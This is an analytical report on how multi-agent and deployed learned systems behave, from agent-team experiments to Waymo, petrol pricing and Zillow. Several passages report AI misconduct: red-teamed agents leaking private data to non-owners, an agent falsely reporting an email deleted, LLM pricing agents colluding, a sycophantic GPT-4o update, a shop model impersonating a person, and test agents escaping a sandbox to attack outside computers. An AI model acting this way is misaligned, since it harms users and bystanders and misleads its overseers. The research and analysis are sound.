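- Decentralised agents debate with one another and try to agree.
- A centralised group has a coordinator that divides up the work and checks the results.
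- A hybrid group has a coordinator, but its members can also talk to one another directly.

The experiment covered six sets of tasks and nine models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, the newest of them from 2025. Every system had the same tools and task instructions.

| Organisation | Tasks completed | Average turns | Error amplification in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
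| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues estimated the amplification figure of 17.2 from the text that the agents produced, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It does not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often. They failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the single-agent rate of 53%, and Kim and colleagues put this ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 for groups in general. The amplification figure did not significantly predict performance once they controlled for other features of the groups.

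Independent agents never exchange messages, so the figure for them cannot come from errors passed between them either. Any mistake one agent makes goes into the joint answer unchecked.

The effect of working in a group depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, centralised groups of agents succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. One agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. On a planning task set in Minecraft, the single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, and every kind of group did worse, with success rates from 17.0% to 34.6%.

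Records of the planning runs suggest why. A single agent could make a stone wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the stones and crafting the wall. In a centralised group, only the third agent did necessary work. One of the others was assigned to research the recipe, which was immediately available, and the other to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of group, the change in success was −0.3%, so the number of agents alone is a poor predictor of whether a system will succeed. But a statistical model that used facts about the task and the group picked the best form of organisation in 87% of the cases that Kim and colleagues had held back for testing, compared with 20% for a random choice. It was much worse at predicting the success rate itself, explaining only about 37% of the variation.

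Kim and colleagues state that all systems had the same total token budget, but their results make this control doubtful. They report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 13.6 for hybrid groups, although the two had almost the same success rate. Hybrid groups must therefore have used nearly five times as many tokens. If other groups also used more, the extra computing may explain part of their gain on financial analysis, and it would make their failures on the planning task more striking.

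### Whether length explains the losses

Adding agents makes runs longer. The curve Kim and colleagues fitted to their data predicts about 157 turns for a group of ten, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Long tasks already tend to have lower success rates and less consistent results, so some of the harm attributed to interaction could be due to length.

The comparison between groups does not fit that explanation well. Independent agents had the shortest runs and the lowest success rate, while decentralised agents took more than twice as many turns and had the highest success rate. Hybrid groups did best on the planning task, although they generally take the most turns. But the groups also differ in how much checking they do, which may hide a harmful effect of longer runs.

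The phone repairs also help test whether the customer lowered success only by making conversations longer. If so, the loss should have grown with the number of steps in the repair, but it shrank from 30 or 40 percentage points on short repairs to under 20 on long ones. This result is less conclusive than it seems, because agents with a customer solved almost none of the repairs that needed more than seven actions, so the loss on those repairs could not have been much larger.

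Length is therefore probably not the whole explanation, but neither experiment tested this directly by holding the number of turns fixed while changing only the number of parties.

### Conflicting instructions

In each phone repair, the agent took orders only from one simulated customer, who wanted one thing, but an agent in an office may hear from many people who want different things. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory, access to a chat server and control of their own computers. Four of the agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent was set up by an owner, but other people could write to it too. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

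The agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners when the requests did not look harmful. One agent gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. Another refused a direct request for a social security number, then revealed the number when the same person asked for the email that contained it.

In another case, a researcher asked an agent to keep a secret and later to delete the email about it. The agent had no tool for deleting individual emails. After the researcher approved a more drastic step, the agent reset its own email program, which cut off its access to the account. It reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email in the online mailbox.

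Shapira and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the agents' lack of a "stakeholder model", a representation of whom the agent serves, who else its actions affect and what it owes to each. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully. The software's instructions named the owner, but a language model receives instructions and all other text in the same form, so it cannot reliably verify who wrote what.

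Conflicting instructions thus leave an agent's goal underspecified even when each request is clear. "Delete this email" is easy to interpret, but it does not establish whether this person may give the order or what the agent should do if the owner would object.

The study shows that such failures can happen but not how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, did not record every failed attempt, and had no comparison group of agents that only their owners could contact. Some failures may also reflect unfinished software. The agents resisted several attacks, including more than 14 variations on one attempt to pass off ordinary text as a system command.

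When a researcher separately asked the two Claude Opus 4.6 agents to move a file, one refused and the other complied. This resembles a small test of consistency, but each agent had its own memory and conversation history, and one pair of responses is not enough to show how much those differences mattered.

### Groups that settle without a plan

Agents can also change one another's behaviour even when nobody makes a mistake or gives a conflicting order. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each round, two random agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five rounds. The instructions did not mention a group or ask for a common choice.

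Matches were rare at first, but every group came to use a single letter. With three of the four models, this took at most about 15 rounds per agent. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. Interaction here produced stable behaviour, much as the learning models with shared interests settle on one of several fixed points instead of becoming chaotic.

In the standard theory of the naming game, every letter is equally likely to win, so the group's choice cannot be predicted. The language models were biased toward some letters, and testing one agent alone did not always reveal the bias. In a version with only the letters Q and M, an agent using Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of its first rounds, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Yet groups of these agents adopted M as their convention more often than Q.

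The preference appeared once the agents had something to remember. They nearly always repeated a letter that had just matched and switched after a failure. After two failures in a row, however, they favored M. An agent that had played M and then Q without a match returned to M 85% of the time. When the order was reversed, it returned to Q only 45% of the time. This small asymmetry influenced later rounds until one letter took over.

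A group can be easier to forecast than its members. Even the best forecaster has a Brier loss of 0.25 when predicting the first choice of an agent with no preference. If the group settled on M in nine runs out of ten, a forecaster who knew this would have an average loss of 0.09. But the forecaster would have to learn that frequency by watching groups, because the first choices of single agents don't reveal it.

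How firmly a convention holds also varies. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter, and measured how many it took to convert the whole group. The share needed ranged from 2% of the population (one agent among 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. All four models are now old, and a choice of letter is much simpler than an office convention. Still, the experiment shows that one persistent member can sometimes change the behaviour of a group that looks settled.

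### Pricing programs

In the naming game both players want to match, but competing sellers have partly opposed interests. Each gains customers by charging less than the other, while both earn more if prices stay high. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) studied sellers whose prices were set by Q-learning programs, which estimate the long-run reward from each action and update the estimate after every result. As Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) recount in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, these programs could learn to charge more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to. Given enough time, they learned to respond to a price cut by charging low prices themselves for several periods. *Institutional AI* (2026) adds that the stability of such high prices depends on timing and on what each seller can observe.

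Some economists doubted that the result mattered in practice, because Q-learning needs long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit it. Language models come already trained. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report experiments in which two language-model agents set prices for competing firms over many periods. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales. It was instructed to maximise long-term profit, without any suggestion to cooperate, and could communicate with its rival only through prices.

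The agents quickly and consistently reached prices above the competitive level, which the researchers calculated from the market's rules as the Nash equilibrium of a single round. Fish and colleagues found the same result when they used GPT-5.2, when demand for the two products was unequal, and when the two firms used different pricing agents.

The researchers then changed only a few lines of the instructions. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and brought profits close to a monopolist's. The market and the agents' basic aim stayed the same, so the wording caused the difference.

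To find out why prices were high, Fish and colleagues returned a simulation to an earlier point, replaced the agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let the simulation continue. This would be impossible with human subjects. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so concern about price wars was one cause of the high prices, though not necessarily the only one.

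These agents were stable, and anyone who knew the earlier results could have roughly forecast their behaviour. Whether the outcome was valid depends on whether it is judged by the firms, which got the profits they asked for, or by their customers, who paid too much. We cannot tell from simulated markets whether the same thing happens in real ones, such as retail petrol, where costs, regulations and rivals keep changing.

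### Checking, voting and human correction

Interaction can also remove errors. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, groups that checked their members' work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, and 31.4% fewer on financial analysis. Independent agents, which did no checking, made 4.6% more than single agents. Centralised groups were particularly good at avoiding omissions, such as forgetting a fact that an agent had already established.

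Checking can also introduce errors. Misunderstood messages and muddled assignments caused errors at a rate of 1.8% in centralised groups and 12.4% in hybrid groups, which had the most complicated arrangements. These errors may partly explain why fewer factual errors did not lead to a higher overall success rate.

Voting works best when agents make different mistakes. If three agents are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. The best forecaster's Brier loss falls from 0.16 to about 0.09, so voting makes the system both more successful and more predictable. If all three err in the same way on the same questions, voting changes neither figure. Agents built on one model can easily share a mistake, as the programs did when they all adopted the same wrong reading of a vague request. If three independent agents are each right only 40% of the time,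 the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues saw agents help and mislead one another. After two agents had responded differently to the request to move a file, their owner reminded them to deal with their email, and they posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Although nobody had told the agents to compare their work, the more cautious one noticed the difference and warned the other, which adopted the stricter policy.

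On another occasion, a researcher wrote to the same two agents claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rightly rejected the claim, but they confirmed their judgement by messaging the account that had supposedly been taken over. Each then treated the other's agreement as further support, although a second agent would have added no protection if the account had really been stolen.

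People corrected some failures quickly. One researcher pressed an agent to make amends for publishing names without consent, until it agreed to leave the chat server. For over an hour the agent kept promising to leave, but a single message from its owner reversed that decision. Another failure took more work to correct, because the owner of the agent that had reset its email program had to restore the account by hand.

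People can also make mistakes when correcting agents, especially when many parties share a channel and it is hard to tell who is causing what. In one incident, an owner saw two agents replying to each other repeatedly, thought they were stuck in an endless loop and shut one of them down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages.

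## Measurements of systems in everyday use

Most of the experiments described so far ran in simulation or lasted a few weeks at most. The five systems below have operated among ordinary customers, drivers and readers long enough to produce systematic records. They are ordered roughly from closed to open conditions.

### Cooling large buildings

A chiller plant cools the water that circulates through a large building. Its controller sets the water's target temperature and how many chillers, pumps and cooling towers run. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), from DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane, tested a learned controller at two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

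The controller's goal was to use as little energy as possible within 59 limits on its actions and 24 limits on measurements such as water temperature. Every five minutes it generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. Ten neural networks predicted the effects of each combination, and the controller discarded those likely to break a limit. It usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the networks disagreed. In 5% of its decisions, or about 14 a day, it tried a promising but less certain option to learn more.

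For three months at each site, the learned controller and Trane's hand-written rules ran the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the commercial building. It kept measurements within their limits about as often as the rules did. Savings were larger in cool weather and at low demand, probably because equipment near its full capacity leaves little to optimise.

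The hand-written rules had nearly always chosen the same settings, so the networks at first learned to predict energy use from conditions such as the weather, and their predictions hardly changed when the settings did. Ordinary measures of accuracy did not reveal this problem. The researchers found it by checking the predictions against known facts, such as that two chillers use more energy than one when demand is low. They eventually trained the networks only on data from days when the learned controller was running, although they had about ten times as much data from the hand-written rules.

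The environment also changed. Temperature readings drifted and then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors, and chillers lost efficiency as dirt built up, until someone cleaned them.

Even the goal was hard to state, because building managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable but had never had to list every limit in advance. One temperature limit depended on six other quantities, some of which the managers could change. Sometimes the limits contradicted one another and left the learned controller no permitted action. The hand-written rules then took over until a person switched the controller back on. The researchers also left some decisions to hand-written rules, such as how many chillers to run. The savings therefore came from the whole arrangement, including the fallback rules and the engineers who kept adjusting the limits.

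*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this evidence comes from two field experiments rather than a lasting roll-out. Luo and colleagues say that their method resembles the one that controls cooling in Google's data centres, where demand is steadier. The survey does not count those data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because it found no public primary source to confirm it.

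### Driverless taxis

Waymo's taxis carry passengers without a human driver in several American cities. City streets are much harder to model than a chiller plant, and other people on them react to what a taxi does. The taxi service therefore suggests that complex surroundings and interaction don't always make learned systems unreliable.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's taxis with human drivers covers 56.7 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo employees, compares the taxis' crashes with police records of crashes by human drivers in the same areas. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, the study found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections and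 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians.

Waymo has since published figures that use the same method but have not been peer reviewed. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95% less common, with about 3 instead of an expected 58. These figures include crashes that other drivers caused.

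The figures for individual cities are useful for testing the claim, because some cities are much more dangerous for human drivers than others.

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
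| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Human drivers' crash rate in San Francisco is 3.4 times their rate in Phoenix, but Waymo's is only 1.2 times as high. Across the five cities, the human rate hardly helps to predict Waymo's. This comparison is rough. Atlanta's figure is based on about seven crashes, and the human rates may differ partly because people in some cities report a larger share of their crashes.

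Waymo's record has also been fairly steady over time. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison, over only 7.1 million miles, that found 80% fewer injury crashes, close to the recent 82%. In a June 2026 post, Waymo says its safety performance held up although its operating environment had changed substantially.

Other people's behaviour still affects how often Waymo's taxis crash. The taxis had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, but they had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those in the human benchmark. The figures do not separate crashes in which the taxi hit the car in front, which a careful driver can avoid, from those in which another car hit the taxi, which a careful driver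 can do little to prevent.

The human benchmark is an estimate that excludes freeways and assumes 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo's researchers also adjusted it for the parts of each city where the taxis drive most. Insurance claims provide a partial check because they do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's taxis had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than recent cars with modern driver assistance. The age of ordinary cars therefore explains little of the difference. No plausible error in the benchmark seems large enough to reverse the result.

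Individual crashes can be surprising even when the crash rate is low and steady. Waymo's taxis drive more than 4 million miles a week, so at 0.67 injury crashes per million miles they would have about 139 in a year. If crashes happen independently and the rate stays the same, the yearly total will fall between about 115 and 163 in 19 years out of 20. But a five-mile trip has roughly a 1 in 300,000 chance of an injury crash, and nobody can predict from the yearly total which trips will have one.

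The crash rate also gives no information about what kinds of failure remain. A strange fault that caused an injury crash once in every 50 million miles would do so about four times a year and might make the news each time. But it would raise the rate only from 0.67 to 0.69 crashes per million miles, too little to stand out from chance variation. Some failures never enter the injury figures at all, such as when driverless taxis stopped during a power cut. The assumption that failures are independent also fails there, because one cause can affect many cars at once.

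### Petrol prices in Germany

Pricing petrol is a simpler task than driving a taxi. A station sets only a few prices, and its owner can measure success in money, but the best price depends on what nearby stations charge. In simulations, pricing programs have learned to keep prices high without being told to. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar effect in Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017.

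Assad and colleagues did not know which stations had bought the software, so they searched each station's price history for abrupt changes in patterns that indicate automated pricing. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became widely available. Stations also choose whether to adopt the software, and a station that expects to become more profitable anyway may be more willing to pay for it. To reduce this problem, the researchers estimated the effect from adoption decisions at the headquarters of petrol brands. This approach works only if those decisions affect a station's margins solely through the software.

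Margins, the difference between price and cost, rose after adoption only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, they rose only if both adopted. Assad and colleagues put that increase at 28% in a 2020 working-paper version, which is a little over 2 cents on a margin of 8 cents a litre.

If the software had only become better at judging demand, a station without competitors should have gained as well. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), conclude in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that the software may have reduced competition. Price records can't establish whether the software learned that undercutting a rival is unprofitable or followed a fixed rule with the same result.

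This is probably the clearest evidence from everyday use that interaction changes a system's effects. Someone who tested the software at one of two stations would have found no change in margins and might have forecast none for the future. That forecast would have been wrong once the other station adopted the software too. A forecaster who knew about both stations could have done better. The results do not suggest that prices became erratic. The outcome was a success for station owners, while drivers paid more for petrol.

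### Ranking posts on Twitter

Twitter, now X, ordered the posts in its feed by how likely each user was to click on, like or share them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared this ranking with a feed that shows the newest posts first, and asked users what they thought of the posts. Pandey and Milli, two of the researchers, describe it as a randomised experiment that they registered in advance and carried out without the platform's cooperation.

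Twitter's ranking showed more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards political opponents than the newest-first feed did. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them. An engagement score can therefore be precisely defined and still not measure what users say they want.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by users' stated preferences, which came closer to what users asked for. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but the researchers found that it might also have the unwanted social side effect of reinforcing echo chambers, in which people mostly see views like their own.

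A later experiment suggests that this kind of harm depends on the choice of goal and is not inevitable on a busy social network. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes how researchers compared an engagement ranking, a newest-first feed and a feed that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts. They analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants weekly. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

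The Twitter audit probably misses part of the effect of ranking, because both feeds drew on posts that people wrote while the engagement ranking was already in use. If writers learn that angry posts reach more readers, they may write more of them, which would make the newest-first feed angrier too. This is the feedback loop of performative prediction. Measuring it would require following a whole network under different rankings for long enough for writers to adapt.

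### Bots that edit Wikipedia

Wikipedia's bots are programs that make repetitive edits, such as repairing links. Most follow rules that people wrote, so they provide evidence about interaction but not about learning. Their environment is very open because anyone can edit most articles and many volunteers run their own bots.

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, analysed all edits in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. They counted reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change by restoring an earlier version of the page. On English Wikipedia, a bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times over the ten years, compared with 3 for humans. But bots edit far more than people do, and a smaller share of their edits were reverts. More notably, reverts between two bots often went back and forth and could continue for years. Tsvetkova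 and colleagues concluded that bots interact "as unpredictably and as inefficiently as the humans".

Geiger and Halfaker disputed this in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017). Both had contributed to Wikipedia for over ten years, and they examined what the bots were doing when reverting one another.

One example began in 2009, when an editor added spaces around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States. A bot then redirected an old title straight to the new one. Seven months later, another editor removed the spaces, and a second bot changed the redirect back. Both bots ran the same code, and each was repairing a link after a person renamed the article, but by the usual definition the second bot had reverted the first.

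In seven language editions of Wikipedia, Geiger and Halfaker found 561,936 cases in which one bot reverted another on an article. In 93.9% of these cases, the reverted bot did not respond on that article, and half of the reverts came at least 62 days after the original edit. Repairs to various kinds of links accounted for 95.8% of the cases. On English Wikipedia, the fights they could identify made up 1.39% of the total, although they say they probably missed some.

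The two studies also counted different things. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across all articles, so two repair bots that reverted each other on different pages would look like they were in a long dispute, even if neither ever reverted the other back on the same page. Geiger and Halfaker's data also cover later years, including a large approved clean-up in 2013 that removed links other bots had added, so their percentages may not hold exactly for the earlier period. Geiger and Halfaker's explanation still fits the evidence better, because they checked samples of the edits. Tsvetkova and colleagues themselves found that most of the disagreement came from bots that maintain links between languages.

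A few of the conflicts were real. From April 2010 to October 2012, two bots reverted each other 41 times over how to write a link, because their developers had given them incompatible rules. In July 2016, a bug made one bot delete parts of references that it was supposed to repair. Another bot kept restoring them, and the two made 396 reverts on 15 pages. The faulty bot's edits were still labelled as rescuing sources. In both cases the developer fixed the problem after other editors pointed it out, but the first conflict had gone unnoticed for more than two years.

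Simple programs with exact tasks can get stuck in a loop that nobody intended, though this seems to be rare on Wikipedia. Bots there appeared to be in conflict and hard to predict when judged only by the log of reverts, but most of their edits were easy to predict from their rules and the history of page titles.

### Comparing the five deployments

| System | Goal | Surroundings | Comparison | Main result |
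|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned cooling control | Least energy within set limits | Weather, ageing equipment, changing demand | Hand-written rules on alternate days | 9% and 13% less energy |
| Waymo's taxis | Reach a destination safely | Streets with drivers, cyclists and pedestrians | Estimated human crashes over the same distance | 82% fewer injury crashes |
| German petrol pricing | Presumably profit | Customers and rival stations | Margins before and after adoption | With two stations, 28% higher margins if both adopt and no change if one does |
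| Twitter's feed | Engagement | People who read and write posts | Newest posts first | More hostile posts, and political posts that users did not prefer |
| Wikipedia's bots | Narrow maintenance tasks | Human editors and other bots | Reverts sorted by purpose | About 96% of reverts were routine link repairs |

Performance does not always get worse as conditions become more open. Self-driving taxis face far more varied situations than pricing software does, but their record is better by the measure most people care about. The troubling effects of the petrol-pricing and Twitter systems were consistent enough to measure and had little to do with erratic behaviour. Those systems served one group's goal and harmed another to some degree, whereas taxi companies and the public both want fewer crashes.

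The table is still weak evidence against the claim, because nobody assigned the conditions at random. The cooling experiment compares two controllers in the same building on alternate days, and the Twitter audit compares two ways of ordering posts on the same network. Neither compares a closed environment with an open one. Waymo chose its cities and has good reason to spend more on safety than a petrol company spends on testing its prices, so careful engineering may hide the difficulty of an environment. The results are also hard to compare because a percentage of energy saved and a percentage of crashes avoided have no common scale.

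Who did the measuring may also matter. Developers helped produce the two most favourable results, for cooling and taxis, while outside researchers studied the petrol stations and Twitter. The insurance claims make it unlikely that bias explains Waymo's record, but the cooling results have no similar outside check.

Finally, a system has to stay in use for some time before anyone can collect this much data about it, and companies may withdraw one that behaves badly long before then. Cruise once ran driverless taxis in San Francisco but has since left the business, so Waymo's 271 million miles come from a system that stayed in use. A fair test of how learned systems cope with open streets would also have to count the projects that failed there or never carried passengers.

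## Case reports of deployed systems that behaved unexpectedly

Case reports can cover systems that did not stay in use, such as a house-buying business that closed after three and a half years and a chatbot update that lasted less than a week. Most of the systems described below served customers. The agents that attacked the company Hugging Face were being tested, but they got into other people's computers.

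Each failure could be due to a vague goal, a changing environment or interaction with others. It could also be due to an ordinary engineering or management mistake, in which case it would be weak evidence about learned systems in particular.

### Zillow's house purchases

In 2018, the American property website Zillow started Zillow Offers, a business that bought houses for cash, made light repairs and tried to resell them within a few months. Its goal was easy to express in money, since Zillow had to pay a price that left a small margin after repairs and fees. To do this, it had to forecast each house's sale price several months ahead, and it relied heavily on statistical models.

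In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 houses, more than twice as many as in the previous quarter, and sold 3,032. In October it stopped making new purchases, blaming a backlog of repairs. In early November it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It also wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it expected to sell them for. Rich Barton, then the chief executive, told investors that house prices had been far less predictable than the company had expected.

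American house prices had risen unusually fast in the first half of the year, and the rise then slowed, which is a distribution shift. There had been a warning in the spring, when Zillow's forecasts were wrong in a profitable direction and houses sold for more than it had predicted.

The size of Zillow's loss depended on how many houses its management chose to buy. If a company pays $400,000 for a house that it expects to sell for $408,000 after costs, and the house sells for 5% less than forecast, the company loses $12,400. The loss is about $1.2 million on 100 such houses and $124 million on 10,000. A slowdown affects all the houses together, so buying more of them does not average the errors out. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that November that Zillow had deliberately raised its offers during the year to buy houses faster.

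Sellers made the problem harder because owners who know their houses well tend to accept offers that are too high and refuse ones that are too low. A buyer whose estimates are right on average will therefore still overpay for the houses it gets.

Opendoor, a larger company in the same business, kept buying that autumn and took no comparable write-down, so the market alone probably doesn't explain Zillow's loss. But Opendoor hadn't solved the forecasting problem either, and it lost heavily in 2022 when rising interest rates cooled the market. The changing environment seems to have caused Zillow's error, and the company's decision to buy quickly made it expensive. A vague goal played no part, because everyone agreed on what counted as a loss.

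### An update that flattered ChatGPT's users

A good answer from a chat assistant is much harder to define. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted conversations in which the model praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

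OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, on 29 April, it said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, on 2 May, it said that the update had combined several changes that each looked helpful when tested alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

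The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, felt that the model's manner was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery, so it had to weigh these testers' impressions against the good results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

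Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of harm from a loosely defined goal. OpenAI knew it did not want its models to flatter people, because its published guidelines already said so. But the ratings measured whether a user liked an answer while reading it. They worked as a proxy reward, like the reward that counted only the attic. Interaction also mattered, because the users who received the flattery supplied the ratings.

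A missing test explains equally well why the model was released, but it does not explain why training produced flattery. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with only the new reward removed, so its account of the cause is an informed judgement. The updated model was consistent enough that anyone who had read a few of its conversations could have predicted that it would agree with the next user.

### A shop run by a language model

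For about a month in the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. Anthropic instructed the model to make money and not go bankrupt, a goal that sounds more exact than pleasing users. The model chose what to stock, searched for suppliers, set prices and exchanged messages with customers, nearly all of whom worked for Anthropic. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, helped set up the experiment and did the physical work.

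In June 2025, Anthropic published an account of a shop run by an AI model. The shop's worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The model did not take up a customer's offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. When customers asked for cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal, it stocked them and sold them below cost. It also gave Anthropic's staff a 25% discount. When someone pointed out that almost all its customers were staff, it announced an end to discounts, but it was offering them again within days. Around 1 April, it claimed for a time to be a person who would wear a blue blazer to deliver goods.

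Anthropic suggested that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it grant requests too readily. Anthropic also blamed a lack of tools and guidance, which is an ordinary engineering fault.

In a second phase, described by Anthropic in December 2025, newer models ran the shop with better tools for searching, tracking costs and keeping customer records. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic also added a second agent as manager. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic gave more credit to fixed procedures than to the manager, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Because several things changed at once, the improvement cannot be attributed to any one of them.

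When the *Wall Street Journal* hosted a version of the shop in its newsroom, reporters still got the system to give stock away, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

Project Vend's goal of making a profit specified a measurable result but left nearly everything else open. Most of the damage came from interaction with customers, who could talk the model into discounts because it had discretion over prices. A vending machine with fixed prices has the same goal and the same customers, but they cannot persuade it to charge less. The fixed procedures helped by removing some of the model's discretion.

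### Driverless taxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's taxis stopped in the streets and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

The power cut did not change the taxis' goal, and they already had a rule for dark traffic lights, which was to treat the junction as one where everyone must stop and take turns. In a post three days later, Waymo said that its taxis had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the power cut. But the taxis sometimes sent requests for Waymo's remote staff to confirm that they had interpreted the situation correctly. The power cut caused so many of these requests at once that staff were slow to reply, and taxis waited in traffic for the replies.

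Suppose, using invented numbers, that the staff can answer ten requests a minute. If eight arrive each minute, hardly anyone waits. If 20 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a minute, and after half an hour a new request has 300 ahead of it and waits 30 minutes. This can happen without any car behaving differently. In a test of one car at one dark junction, the car would have stopped, sent a request, received an answer and driven on, so the test would not have revealed the backlog.

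The rare condition in the environment set off the failure, and the cars' shared dependence on the remote staff spread it across the fleet. Learning had little to do with it, since a telephone exchange with too few operators would fail in the same way. An ordinary shortage of capacity therefore explains the case at least as well as any of the three conditions. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

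An earlier incident at another company also involved a shared service that failed for many cars at once. In August 2023, about ten of Cruise's driverless taxis stopped in a San Francisco street on the night of a music festival, and Cruise blamed an overloaded mobile network.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain a hidden code called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. The agents could fetch software packages from a store that many of them shared.

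Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

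The instructions clearly allowed agents to exploit only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

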